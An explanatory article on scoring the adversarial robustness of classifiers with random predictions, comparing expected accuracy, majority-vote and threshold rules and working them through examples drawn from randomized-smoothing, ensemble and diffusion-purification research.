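# How to score the robustness of a classifier whose predictions are random

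## Why a random classifier has no single robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda". The standard score for its robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly after an attacker has changed them within a fixed limit. This score has a clear meaning if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. But some classifiers draw random numbers at every prediction, often as a defence, and may get an attacked picture right on one try and wrong on the next. Whether the attack succeeded then depends on the rule for counting these results, and different rules can give the same classifier very different scores.

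### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for barely visible changes that would make a network err and found one for every sample they tried.

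The changes differ from ordinary noise because they are found by a search. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, a network still labelled 51% of them correctly, but it labelled none correctly after far smaller changes chosen to fool it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

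An attacker with no limit could replace the panda with a picture of a bus. As Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), evaluators therefore set a perturbation limit, a maximum distance between the original picture and the altered one, small enough that a person would still give both the same label. A common choice is 8/255 in the "ℓ∞" distance, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The "ℓ2" distance instead caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels strongly if the rest barely change. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which distance and limit were used.

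Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's design and trained weights, so it can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake. The usual white-box attack takes a small step in that direction, trims the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Against a random classifier, a white-box attacker ordinarily knows how the random numbers are generated but can't predict which ones will come next. At the other extreme, *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) studies decision-based attackers, who see only the labels the classifier returns.

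A deterministic classifier always returns the same label for the same image, so the evaluator needs to query it only once per image. The evaluator runs the attack on each of S test images and feeds each finished image to the classifier. An image is broken if its label is wrong. If b images are broken, robust accuracy is (S − b)/S. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used 256 test images per dataset. With that many, 64 broken images would give a robust accuracy of 75%, and each further broken image would lower it by about 0.4 percentage points.

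Evaluators differ in how they treat images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, discard these images and take the share of the remainder that survives the attack. Other evaluators keep them and count them as broken. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and still gets 450 of those right after the attack, the first convention gives 50% and the second 45%. A random classifier complicates the first convention, because the images it gets right before the attack may change from one try to the next.

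Under any counting rule, a stronger attack might succeed on images where the evaluator's attack failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, apart from sampling error.

### Classifiers that draw random numbers

Gao and colleagues describe a common belief behind random defences, which is that randomness at prediction time makes adversarial inputs harder to find. Four kinds of classifier use randomness in different places.

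- Random input transformations change the picture in some chance way before classification, for example by rotating it through an angle anywhere between −90 and 90 degrees.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label.
- A randomized ensemble holds several trained classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction.
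- Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, so that the attacker's changes may vanish with the noise before an ordinary classifier sees the result.

Randomness can also arise without being intended as a defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention measurement errors, noisy communication channels and human labellers who are unsure of the answer, all of which create the same counting problem.

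Attackers usually respond to the randomness by averaging gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, they compute the gradient under many settings of the random numbers and follow the average. Since they cannot tell which setting will come up, they look for a single alteration that fools the classifier on most of them.

An attack that does not account for randomness can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took HopSkipJump, a strong decision-based attack, and randomly changed one in twenty of the answers it received. The median alteration it needed rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Their own attack, which estimates the noise and adjusts its number of queries, still needed only 0.006. An evaluator who ran only HopSkipJump would have overestimated the classifier's robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in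 Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that gradient-based attacks on diffusion purification can also give a false sense of robustness.

### One draw, and the probability of a correct label

A draw is one setting of all the random numbers a classifier uses for one prediction. The draw is the angle in random rotation, the choice of member in a randomized ensemble, and the noise in diffusion purification.

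The word "all" matters in that last case. Lucas and colleagues describe DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence that Nie and colleagues published in 2022, as random only in the noise it adds at the start. Kassis and colleagues treat the removal of that noise as random too, with further noise added at each step. On their description, fixing only the starting noise does not fix the whole draw.

With the draw fixed, the classifier is deterministic again. With the draw left to chance, each attacked image has a per-image accuracy p: the probability, over draws, that the classifier labels this image correctly. For an attacked image x′ with true label y, and random numbers r,

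p = Pr<sub>r</sub>[f(x′; r) = y],

where f(x′; r) is the label that the classifier returns. Lucas and colleagues use the same definition, and point out that a deterministic classifier can only score 0% or 100% on any one image.

The probability p that the classifier labels an image correctly depends on the exact image, including any alteration an attacker has made. The same photograph has a different p if it is altered differently or left unaltered, and even the unaltered photograph may have a p below 1. A white-box attacker who averages gradients is in effect trying to lower p, and may get it to 0.3 but never to 0.

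The definition describes repeated predictions only if each one uses an independent random draw. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues include this condition in their formal account of a probabilistic classifier, in which every repeated query gives an independent sample from the same distribution. A system that stores its first answer or reuses its random numbers does not meet the condition.

This matters in practice because many images have a p between 0 and 1. In tests of DiffPure, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that for 46.3% of images the attack worked on some purifications and failed on others. Their explanation is that different purifications of an image can have different weak spots, so an alteration that defeats some of them does not defeat the rest.

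### Five attacked images

Suppose an attacker has finished attacking five test images, and the classifier's per-image accuracies are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The classifier gets the first image right on every draw and the last one wrong nine times in ten, mostly with the same wrong label. Three ways of turning these five numbers into one score give the following results.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
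| Expected accuracy (the average over draws) | 64% |
| Majority-vote accuracy (the most frequent label over unlimited draws is correct) | 80% |
| k-attempt accuracy for k = 10 (the label is correct on all of ten independent draws) | 27% |

The spread between 27% and 80% contains no measurement error, because the example takes the five probabilities as known. Further testing would therefore not narrow it. Measurement error would add further variation. An evaluator who tried each image only once could see anything from one to five correct labels, and so report a score between 20% and 100%.

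The three rules differ only on images with p between 0 and 1. All three give full credit to an image with p = 1 and none to an image with p = 0. For a deterministic classifier, p is always 0 or 1, so there is no need to name a counting rule.

The scoring rules can disagree about which of two classifiers is better. A deterministic classifier that stays correct under attack on three of the five images scores 60% under every rule. The random classifier scores slightly higher than that on expected accuracy and much higher on majority vote, but less than half as much under the ten-attempt rule. A paper that compares a random defence with a deterministic one can therefore reverse their ranking by changing only the scoring rule.

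### How the system answers and how the evaluator counts

Majority vote, described above as a rule for counting, is also a way to build a classifier, and papers often conflate the two. A deployed system may answer from a single draw, or it may run several and return the most frequent label. The evaluator then needs a separate rule for deciding, from the system's answers, whether an image counts as broken.

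If the classifier in the example answers from a single draw, 64% of its answers on the five attacked images will be correct over many tries. The 80% figure applies only to a system that classifies each image many times and takes a vote, which takes correspondingly more computing time.

Kassis and colleagues propose changing the system to use voting, instead of purifying each image once and classifying the result. They report two scores side by side that are easy to misread. Wor.Rob scores the single-purification system and counts an image as broken if any of several purifications leads to a wrong label. MV.Rob scores the voting system and counts an image as broken if the vote is wrong. The scores differ in both the system and the counting rule, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the counting rule alone.

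The main set-ups in four papers show how freely the two choices combine.

| Work | How the system answers | When an image counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Vote over 500 draws | The vote is wrong |
| Lucas and colleagues, on randomized smoothing | Vote over n noisy copies, including n = 100 | Any of several repeated votes is wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | One purification | Any of ten purifications fails; they also report the average over the ten |
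| Kassis and colleagues, main tests on small photographs | One purification, or a vote over ten | Any of ten purifications fails, or the vote is wrong |

As the set-up that Lucas and colleagues chose illustrates, voting does not settle the evaluator's question, because a vote over a limited number of draws is still random. With three draws, the vote on an image with p = 0.6 is wrong about 35% of the time if all the wrong answers carry the same label. An attacker who sends that image again gets a new vote with new draws, and the evaluator must still decide whether one wrong vote among several counts as a failure. The relevant probability for such a system is that a whole vote is right, which generally differs from p.

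As the number of draws per vote grows, that probability moves towards 0 or 1 for most images, and the system becomes close to deterministic. With the 500 draws that Gao and colleagues used, the vote would misclassify an image with p = 0.6 less than once in 100,000 times. A system that voted this way on the five example images would score almost exactly 80% on all three rules, at least until the attacker chose new alterations to defeat the vote. For images with p close to 0.5, even a large vote can be right on one run and wrong on the next.

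## Expected accuracy over draws

For a system that answers from a single draw, the simplest score is the average of the per-image accuracies. The attacker first chooses one alteration for each test image, the one that makes p as small as possible. Expected accuracy is the mean of the resulting values. With S test images, where image x<sub>j</sub> has true label y<sub>j</sub>,

expected accuracy = (1/S) Σ<sub>j</sub> min<sub>δ</sub> Pr<sub>r</sub>[f(x<sub>j</sub> + δ; r) = y<sub>j</sub>],

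where δ runs over all alterations within the perturbation limit.

The minimum is outside the probability, so the attacker must choose δ before the classifier draws r. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a similar formula with the two in the opposite order, which describes a stronger attacker who knows the draw. No evaluator can search every δ, so in practice each p is the value for the most effective δ that an attack found.

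For the five attacked images, the score is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/5 = 64%, so an attacker who sends each image once should expect 36% of the attempts to succeed. The failure rate over many independent users is also 36%. If 1,000 users each submit one of the five images, 200 users per image, the system will give about 360 wrong labels, about 180 of them for the last image. The score does not describe an attacker who sends the same image until the classifier mislabels it.

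### What one draw per image estimates

The evaluation that takes the least compute classifies each finished image once and reports the share of correct labels. This single-draw evaluation gives an unbiased estimate of expected accuracy, so if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with new draws, the results would average out to the true value. If a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, an image's expected score is p, its probability of being labeled correctly, and the expected mean score is therefore the mean of p. This holds whether the values of p are all alike or widely spread. The sampling error is very large on five images but shrinks as the number of images grows.

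A single draw provides almost no information about any one image, since an image with p = 0.6 still fails four times in ten. Kassis and colleagues report a single-draw robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure on 256 photographs, so the classifier labelled 123 of them correctly after one purification each. That accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the mean, but one correct label is poor evidence that any of those 123 images is safe. Some of them would probably fail on the next purification, while some of the other 133 would pass.

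The estimate is unbiased only if the final test uses a fresh draw. Many attacks check their image after every step and stop at the first wrong label. If p stays at 0.9 and the attack makes ten such checks, at least one will give a wrong label about 65% of the time. An evaluator who counts that label as the result will record far more failures than the 10% that a fresh draw would give.

### The case against averaging

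Kassis and colleagues call single-purification evaluation "statistically invalid" because one purification cannot reveal how likely an image is to be misclassified. This objection holds for individual images but not for the average, which can be estimated without knowing any individual p. They also say that the practice inflates robustness. A single-draw result does tend to be higher than a score that counts an image as broken after one failure in ten, but it is not biased upward as an estimate of expected accuracy, which the stricter score doesn't measure.

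*Stochastic Security* (2020) had earlier reported that attackers and defenders usually evaluated random classifiers with one draw, or with the 10 to 30 draws that the attack itself used. It argues that a fair evaluation needs enough draws to approximate a classifier that averages the network's outputs over all possible draws and then picks the highest-scoring label. That classifier is deterministic, so the argument is sound for a deployed system that averages, but not for one that answers from a single draw.

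Kassis and colleagues' second criticism is of Avg.Rob, which estimates expected accuracy from several purifications of each image. They write that "a few fragile samples can dominate this metric". This cannot happen, because each of the S images contributes at most 1/S to the score. With 256 images, even ten that fail on every draw lower the score by only 3.9 percentage points in total.

A failure rate should include every error, even if a few images produce most of them. Of the five images, the last alone produces 180 of the 360 errors. Majority voting, which Kassis and colleagues prefer, doesn't give fragile images less weight either. Each image still counts for 1/S, and an image with p = 0.1 gets no credit from a large vote if most of its labels are the same wrong one.

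What survives of the objection is that a mean hides how p is distributed. Take two classifiers under attack:

- The first is always right on 60% of the images and always wrong on the other 40%.
- The second is right with probability 0.6 on every image.

Suppose one classifier is always right on 60% of images and always wrong on the rest, while a second is right with probability 0.6 on each independent draw, whatever the image. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%. A single draw per image can't distinguish them, since a randomly chosen image passes with probability 0.6 either way. Two draws per image can, because the first classifier never gives one right and one wrong answer to the same image, while the second does so on 48% of images. If an image counts as correct only when ten draws are all right, the first classifier still scores 60%, but the second scores below 1%.

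Real defences can lie between these extremes, as DiffPure did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so the mean alone leaves out a lot of information. Evaluators with several draws per image can publish the distribution of p alongside its mean without more draws.

### Why the theory uses this score

The score entered theoretical work through game theory. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat defence as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker then alters the inputs to maximise the expected error. The defender may use a mixture, their name for a randomized ensemble. For two-class problems with a small penalty on the attacker for making changes, they prove that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier.

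Their toy example shows where the advantage comes from. An attacker can break 8 points in a small data set. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples, protects 5 of them but exposes 4 others, so the attacker can still break 7. A random choice between the original classifier and a second one does slightly better. Two of the old attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new attacks work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

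The mixture scores higher because expected accuracy counts an attack that works half the time as half a success. Eleven points are now open to attack, and an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed on all of them. The theorem is therefore about expected accuracy and doesn't automatically carry over to other scores.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition from mixtures to every random classifier. The loss on an image is the probability of a wrong label, and the "adversarial risk" is the mean, over all images, of the worst loss an attacker can cause. Expected accuracy is one minus this risk.

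This definition makes guarantees possible. If no permitted alteration can change the probability of any set of labels by more than t, the probability of the correct label falls by at most t on every image, and so does the mean over all images. Adding random noise to the image ensures such a bound, and stronger noise makes t smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper reports networks with over 82% accuracy before any attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 alterations of size 0.5. The 45% is a lower bound on accuracy under these alterations, whereas measuring accuracy by running an attack gives an upper bound.

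### Ensembles that need no sampling

For most random classifiers, an evaluator can only estimate p. A finite randomized ensemble is an exception. If it picks member f<sub>i</sub> with known probability α<sub>i</sub>, then for an attacked image x′

p = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> · 1[f<sub>i</sub>(x′) = y],

where the bracket counts 1 if that member is right and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator runs every member once and adds up the probabilities of those that are right. With two members chosen 80% and 20% of the time, p can only be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.

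Pinot and colleagues scored their 2020 defence by its expected accuracy over draws. They trained one network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first, then used the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, they reported 55% for this mixture, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Without an attack, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80% against 83%.

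These scores were exact for the altered images that the attack had found. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack had not found the worst alterations. It followed the average gradient of the members. For linear classifiers, they proved that this is equivalent to attacking a classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. In their example, the ensemble has two equally likely members, each of which can be fooled by some alteration. Either alteration would lower p to 0.5, but one in the averaged direction can fool neither member and leave p at 1.

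Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time, adjusting the alteration to fool each one and keeping the change if expected accuracy does not rise. They tested five network designs on CIFAR-10, comparing a single adversarially trained network with a two-member ensemble that needs the same computation per prediction. They put the improvement originally claimed for such ensembles at about 15 percentage points. Against ARC, the ensemble did worse than the single network.

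In a follow-up paper that helps to explain the failure, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note that the 2020 training method yields a second member that an attacker can fool on every image. We can use this to calculate an upper bound on the score. Suppose the first member withstands attack on 42% of images, like the single network. Then p is at most 0.8 on those images, because the attacker can fool the second member, and at most 0.2 on the other 58%, where the attacker can fool the first. The mean is therefore at most 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 45%, ten points below the published figure. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that Zhang and colleagues had independently broken the same defence.

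Randomized ensembles can still be useful. On some images, an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but never both with the same alteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in the follow-up that choosing randomly between the two classifiers beats using the better one alone exactly when the share of such images exceeds the difference between the classifiers' failure rates under attack. It is then best to pick each classifier half the time.

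For example, suppose two classifiers each fail on 50% of images under attack. Suppose also that for 20% of all images, either classifier can be fooled, but no single alteration fools both. Choosing a classifier at random with equal probability lowers the expected failure rate from 50% to 40%, because those 20% now fail only half the time (p = 0.5). In practice such images are uncommon, since an alteration that fools one network often fools another.

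### Random pre-processing, scored in two ways

Gao and colleagues use more than one score for random changes to the input. Their main experiments take votes over 500 draws, which do not estimate the failure rate of a system that answers from one draw. Their theory starts with single draws but, unlike expected accuracy, excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack.

Leaving these inputs out can change which classifier looks better. In their model, each input is one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier looks only at the sign. The random version adds noise to the number first. If the attacker can shift the input by 0.5 and the added noise also has standard deviation 1, their formulas give these values:

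| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise, one draw | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |

The noisy classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack, but a larger share of its correct answers survives because it already misclassifies many of the inputs near the boundary, which are the easiest to attack. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about such defences in general, that their apparent robustness comes from errors the randomness introduces. In their model, a vote over enough draws cancels the noise and restores the values in the first row.

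## Majority vote over several draws

A vote over K draws runs the classifier K times on the same attacked image x′, with independent random numbers r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>K</sub>, and returns the most common answer:

V<sub>K</sub>(x′) = the most frequent label among f(x′; r<sub>1</sub>), …, f(x′; r<sub>K</sub>).

Majority-vote accuracy is the share of the S test images on which the vote is right:

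majority-vote accuracy = (1/S) Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[V<sub>K</sub>(x′<sub>j</sub>) = y<sub>j</sub>].

A vote over a finite K is still random, so the expected value of this score is the mean over images of the probability that the vote is right. As K grows, the vote approaches the ideal vote, which picks the label with the highest probability over all draws. The ideal vote always gives the same answer unless labels tie for the highest probability. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses another way to make a vote deterministic, in which the operator picks the K draws once and reuses them for every image.

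### Ties and averaged scores

An even K allows ties. Kassis and colleagues vote over ten purifications and write that an attack succeeds only if more than half of them are misclassified, so a five-five split counts as correct. If p is 0.6 and every error carries the same wrong label, ten draws split evenly 20% of the time. On the five attacked images from the earlier example, a ten-draw vote scores 73.4% if ties count as correct and 65.3% if they count as wrong. Picking one of the tied labels at random gives 69.3%, the same score as a nine-draw vote. An odd K prevents ties when there are only two labels, but with three or more, five draws can still split two, two and one.

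Instead of voting, some systems average the network's score for each label over the K draws and return the label with the highest average. The two methods can disagree. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three draws. It wins the vote by two to one, but its average score is only 0.43, so averaging returns the other label. The per-image accuracy p records only how often a draw picks the correct label, so it can't be used to predict the result of averaging.

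### How a vote changes p

With two labels and an odd K, the vote is right if more than half of the draws are right, which has probability

v<sub>K</sub>(p) = Σ<sub>i > K/2</sub> (K choose i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>K−i</sup>.

This moves values of p above one half towards 1 and values below one half towards 0. The table applies the formula to the five attacked images, treating all errors on an image as the same wrong label.

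| Per-image accuracy p | Vote over 5 draws | Vote over 11 | Vote over 101 | Ideal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| Score | 67.3% | 70.1% | 79.2% | 80% |

A five-draw vote scores only about three points more than the 64% that single draws give. It stays well below the ideal vote's 80% because accuracy on the two images with p = 0.6 rises slowly as draws are added. The number of draws a vote needs depends on how far p is from one half. A vote that is right 99% of the time needs five draws if p is 0.9, about 130 if p is 0.6, and roughly 13,500 if p is 0.51. A paper that reports a vote score therefore has to state the number of draws, K.

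With more than two labels, the ideal vote is right whenever the correct label is more likely than any single wrong label, so the result depends on how the wrong labels share the remaining probability as well as on p. A correct label with p = 0.4 wins if three wrong labels have probability 0.2 each, and loses if one wrong label has the whole 0.6. In a ten-class problem, the correct label can win with p just above 0.1.

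This affects which alteration an attacker should choose. Suppose one alteration lowers p to 0.3 and spreads the errors evenly over seven wrong labels, while another lowers p only to 0.45 but sends every error to the same label. The first is better against a system that answers from one draw, but only the second defeats the ideal vote. An evaluator who tests a voting system on images altered to fool single draws may therefore overestimate its robustness.

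### The vote's error is at most twice the single-draw error

Let W be the share of the K draws that give a wrong label.

1. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least 1/2, so the indicator 1[vote wrong] is never more than 2W.
2. The expected value of W is 1 − p, so Pr[vote wrong] ≤ 2(1 − p).

Averaging over the images gives the same inequality for the two scores, for any K and any number of labels. The inequality also holds if the attacker picks a different alteration for each system, because the best attack on single draws lowers their score at least as much as the best attack on the vote would. Published figures can still violate the inequality if the attack on the single-draw system was too weak.

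In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) state the inequality for two classes, a weighted vote over many classifiers, and alterations drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the image. They extend it to a stricter count, in which an image is broken if any of n sampled alterations fools the vote. Those alterations produce n different images, whereas the draws here are repeated predictions on one image. The bound also helps in training. A vote's error on an image jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods can't reduce it directly. The average error of the single classifiers changes smoothly, and lowering it lowers the upper bound on the vote's error.

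The factor of two in the proof cannot be reduced. Suppose there are two labels and that, under attack, 20% of images have p = 1 and the other 80% have p just below one half. Expected accuracy is almost 60%, but the ideal vote's accuracy is only 20%. If every image has p = 0.4, expected accuracy is 40% and the ideal vote scores 0%. Adding a vote to a random defence can therefore make it worse. With two labels, the ideal vote changes an image's score from p to 0 if p is below one half and from p to 1 if p is above one half, so overall accuracy falls whenever the total decrease is larger than the total increase.

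### Randomized smoothing, where the vote is the classifier

In the systems above, voting is something an operator adds to a random classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the vote. They take an ordinary "base" classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g as the ideal vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr<sub>ε</sub>[f(x + ε) = c],

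where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. No one can compute g exactly if f is a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling.

Their prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies and counts the two most frequent labels. It returns the more frequent one if a margin at least that large would have probability at most α were the two labels equally likely. Otherwise it abstains. With n = 100, α = 0.001 and only two possible labels, the top label needs at least 67 of the 100 votes. For an image with p = 0.6, the procedure therefore abstains more than nine times in ten. With 1,000 copies, it almost always returns a label.

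The procedure returns a label other than g(x), the ideal vote, with probability at most α. An attacker who can send the image again gets another chance at such a label, again with probability at most α. The guarantee does not limit how often g itself is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues also give a certificate, a distance within which no alteration can change g's answer. Suppose the base classifier returns the top label with probability at least p<sub>A</sub> on noisy copies of the unaltered image, and any other label with probability at most p<sub>B</sub>. Then g returns the top label for every alteration with ℓ2 size below

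R = (σ/2) (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With two labels this becomes R = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>).

The two-label proof works by finding the worst base classifier. An alteration δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that correctly label a share p<sub>A</sub> of the original cloud, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its accuracy there is Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the size of the alteration. The vote stays correct as long as this accuracy exceeds one half, which means |δ| < σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>).

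The same expression shows that the certificate guarantees little about a single draw. With σ = 0.25 and p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. An alteration of size 0.5 is within that radius, so it cannot change the ideal vote. But p on the altered image may be as low as 0.63, so a system that classified only one noisy copy could be wrong 37% of the time.

Since p<sub>A</sub> is unknown, the certificate also has to come from samples. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for its probability, which they put into the formula. They set α = 0.001, so the stated radius is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. Large radii need many samples. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit is α<sup>1/n</sup>, so with σ = 0.25 a hundred copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38, and 100,000 copies about 0.95. On ImageNet,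 a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier with this σ had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

The certificate and the prediction procedure both refer to g, the ideal vote, but users receive an answer based on a sample. An attacker can exploit this difference by altering an input so that the correct label is only barely ahead. The ideal vote is then still right, but the procedure abstains most of the time. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure abstained on 12% of predictions with 100 noisy copies of each photograph, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

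Abstentions need their own counting rule. Certified accuracy counts them against the classifier. If a system gets 60 of 100 attacked images right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its accuracy is 60% under this rule but 86% if the abstentions are left out.

### Does a larger K make a classifier more robust?

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) conclude that the number of draws used in prediction does not influence robustness. Their networks average scores instead of counting labels, and they note that their results do not apply directly to the vote that Cohen and colleagues use. They tested six random networks on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. Some had random weights, some added noise to the input, and some used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. The attack took one step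 along a gradient computed from 100 draws. The table gives the percentage of images each network labelled correctly with one draw and with the average of 100.

| Network | Unaltered images, 1 → 100 draws | Attacked images, 1 → 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, Bayesian training | 83.0 → 85.2 | 35.8 → 36.5 |
| Random weights, "infinite mixture" | 79.2 → 85.7 | 44.7 → 48.0 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0 → 88.6 | 36.2 → 35.9 |
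| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8 → 88.3 | 40.6 → 39.7 |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 (CIFAR-10) | 92.1 → 92.7 | 42.6 → 42.8 |
| Dropout, rate 0.6 (CIFAR-10) | 92.7 → 93.7 | 47.2 → 47.0 |

Accuracy under attack changes by less than one percentage point in five of the six networks. The sixth, the infinite mixture, gains 3.3 points, which is well outside the variation between the ten repeated runs, so the paper's phrase "does not influence" is too strong even for its own data.

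Their explanation is that two effects cancel. With more draws, the classifier's gradient lines up better with the attack, which helps the attacker, but the gradient also gets shorter, which helps the defender. For a given attack, the expected product of the two stays the same. This argument shows only that an average stays the same, but robustness depends on how often a quantity crosses a threshold. In a majority vote, for example, the expected share of correct draws is p for every K, but the chance that this share exceeds one half changes with K. For the two images with p = 0.6, that chance rises from 0.6 to 0.98.

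We would expect a flat result if few images have a p well away from both 0 and 1, or if the gains on images with p above one half offset the losses on those below it. Neither condition always holds. Kassis and colleagues found that voting over more draws raised the accuracy of diffusion purification under attack.

### A threshold that links the scores

The ideal vote with two labels counts an attack as successful if it fools more than half of the draws. Nothing forces the limit to be one half. A threshold rule counts an attack on an image if it fools more than a fraction t of draws, so the score is

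A(t) = the share of images with 1 − p ≤ t.

For the five attacked images, the fractions of draws fooled are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9.

| Threshold t | Images that survive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 to just under 0.4 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.9 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.9 and above | 5 | 100% |

At t = 0.5, the rule agrees with the ideal vote except on ties and on images with several competing wrong labels. As t approaches 0, the rule gets closer to counting an image as broken if any draw gives a wrong label. With K observed draws, one wrong label is enough whenever t is below 1/K.

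Expected accuracy is the average of A(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An image with per-image accuracy p counts towards A(t) at every threshold from 1 − p to 1, a range of length p, so it contributes p to the average. In the example, the average is 0.1 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%. A plot of A(t) therefore contains the expected accuracy, the two-label vote and the strict count.

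In *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a defence that assembles a new ensemble for every prediction, randomly choosing the number of networks, their designs, and how much smoothing noise each was trained for. They classify each attacked image many times and count the attack as successful if the most frequent label is wrong or if a wrong label's share of the predictions reaches 0.3. (Their formula is not explicit that the 0.3 applies only to wrong labels, but otherwise a correct label with a 30% share would count as a successful attack.) They scored the smoothed classifiers used for comparison in the same way.

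On the five example images, a threshold of 0.3 gives a score of 40%, half the majority-vote score. Qin and colleagues describe the threshold as the highest acceptable probability of a wrong prediction. By that standard 0.3 is still generous, since an image can pass even if the system mislabels it more than a quarter of the time.

### Scoring by vote a system that does not vote

The most serious misuse of the majority vote is using it to score a system that answers from one draw. On the five images, this overstates accuracy by 16 points, and the error can be much larger. With two labels, a system with an ideal-vote score of 80% can have an expected accuracy anywhere from 40% to 90%. With ten labels, the lower end drops to about 8%, because the correct label can win the vote with little more than a tenth of the draws.

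Kassis and colleagues call majority voting a "more stable and accurate evaluation method" and recommend it as the standard for evaluating diffusion purification. This invites readers to confuse the robustness of a voting system with that of a purifier that answers after one run. Majority voting is the right score for the voting system they propose. For a single-run purifier, the vote is more stable because it removes randomness that users would face.

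The opposite mistake is to score a voting system on single draws. This understates the system's accuracy on images where p, the probability that a single draw is correct, is above one half. When there are only two labels, it overstates accuracy on images where p is below one half.

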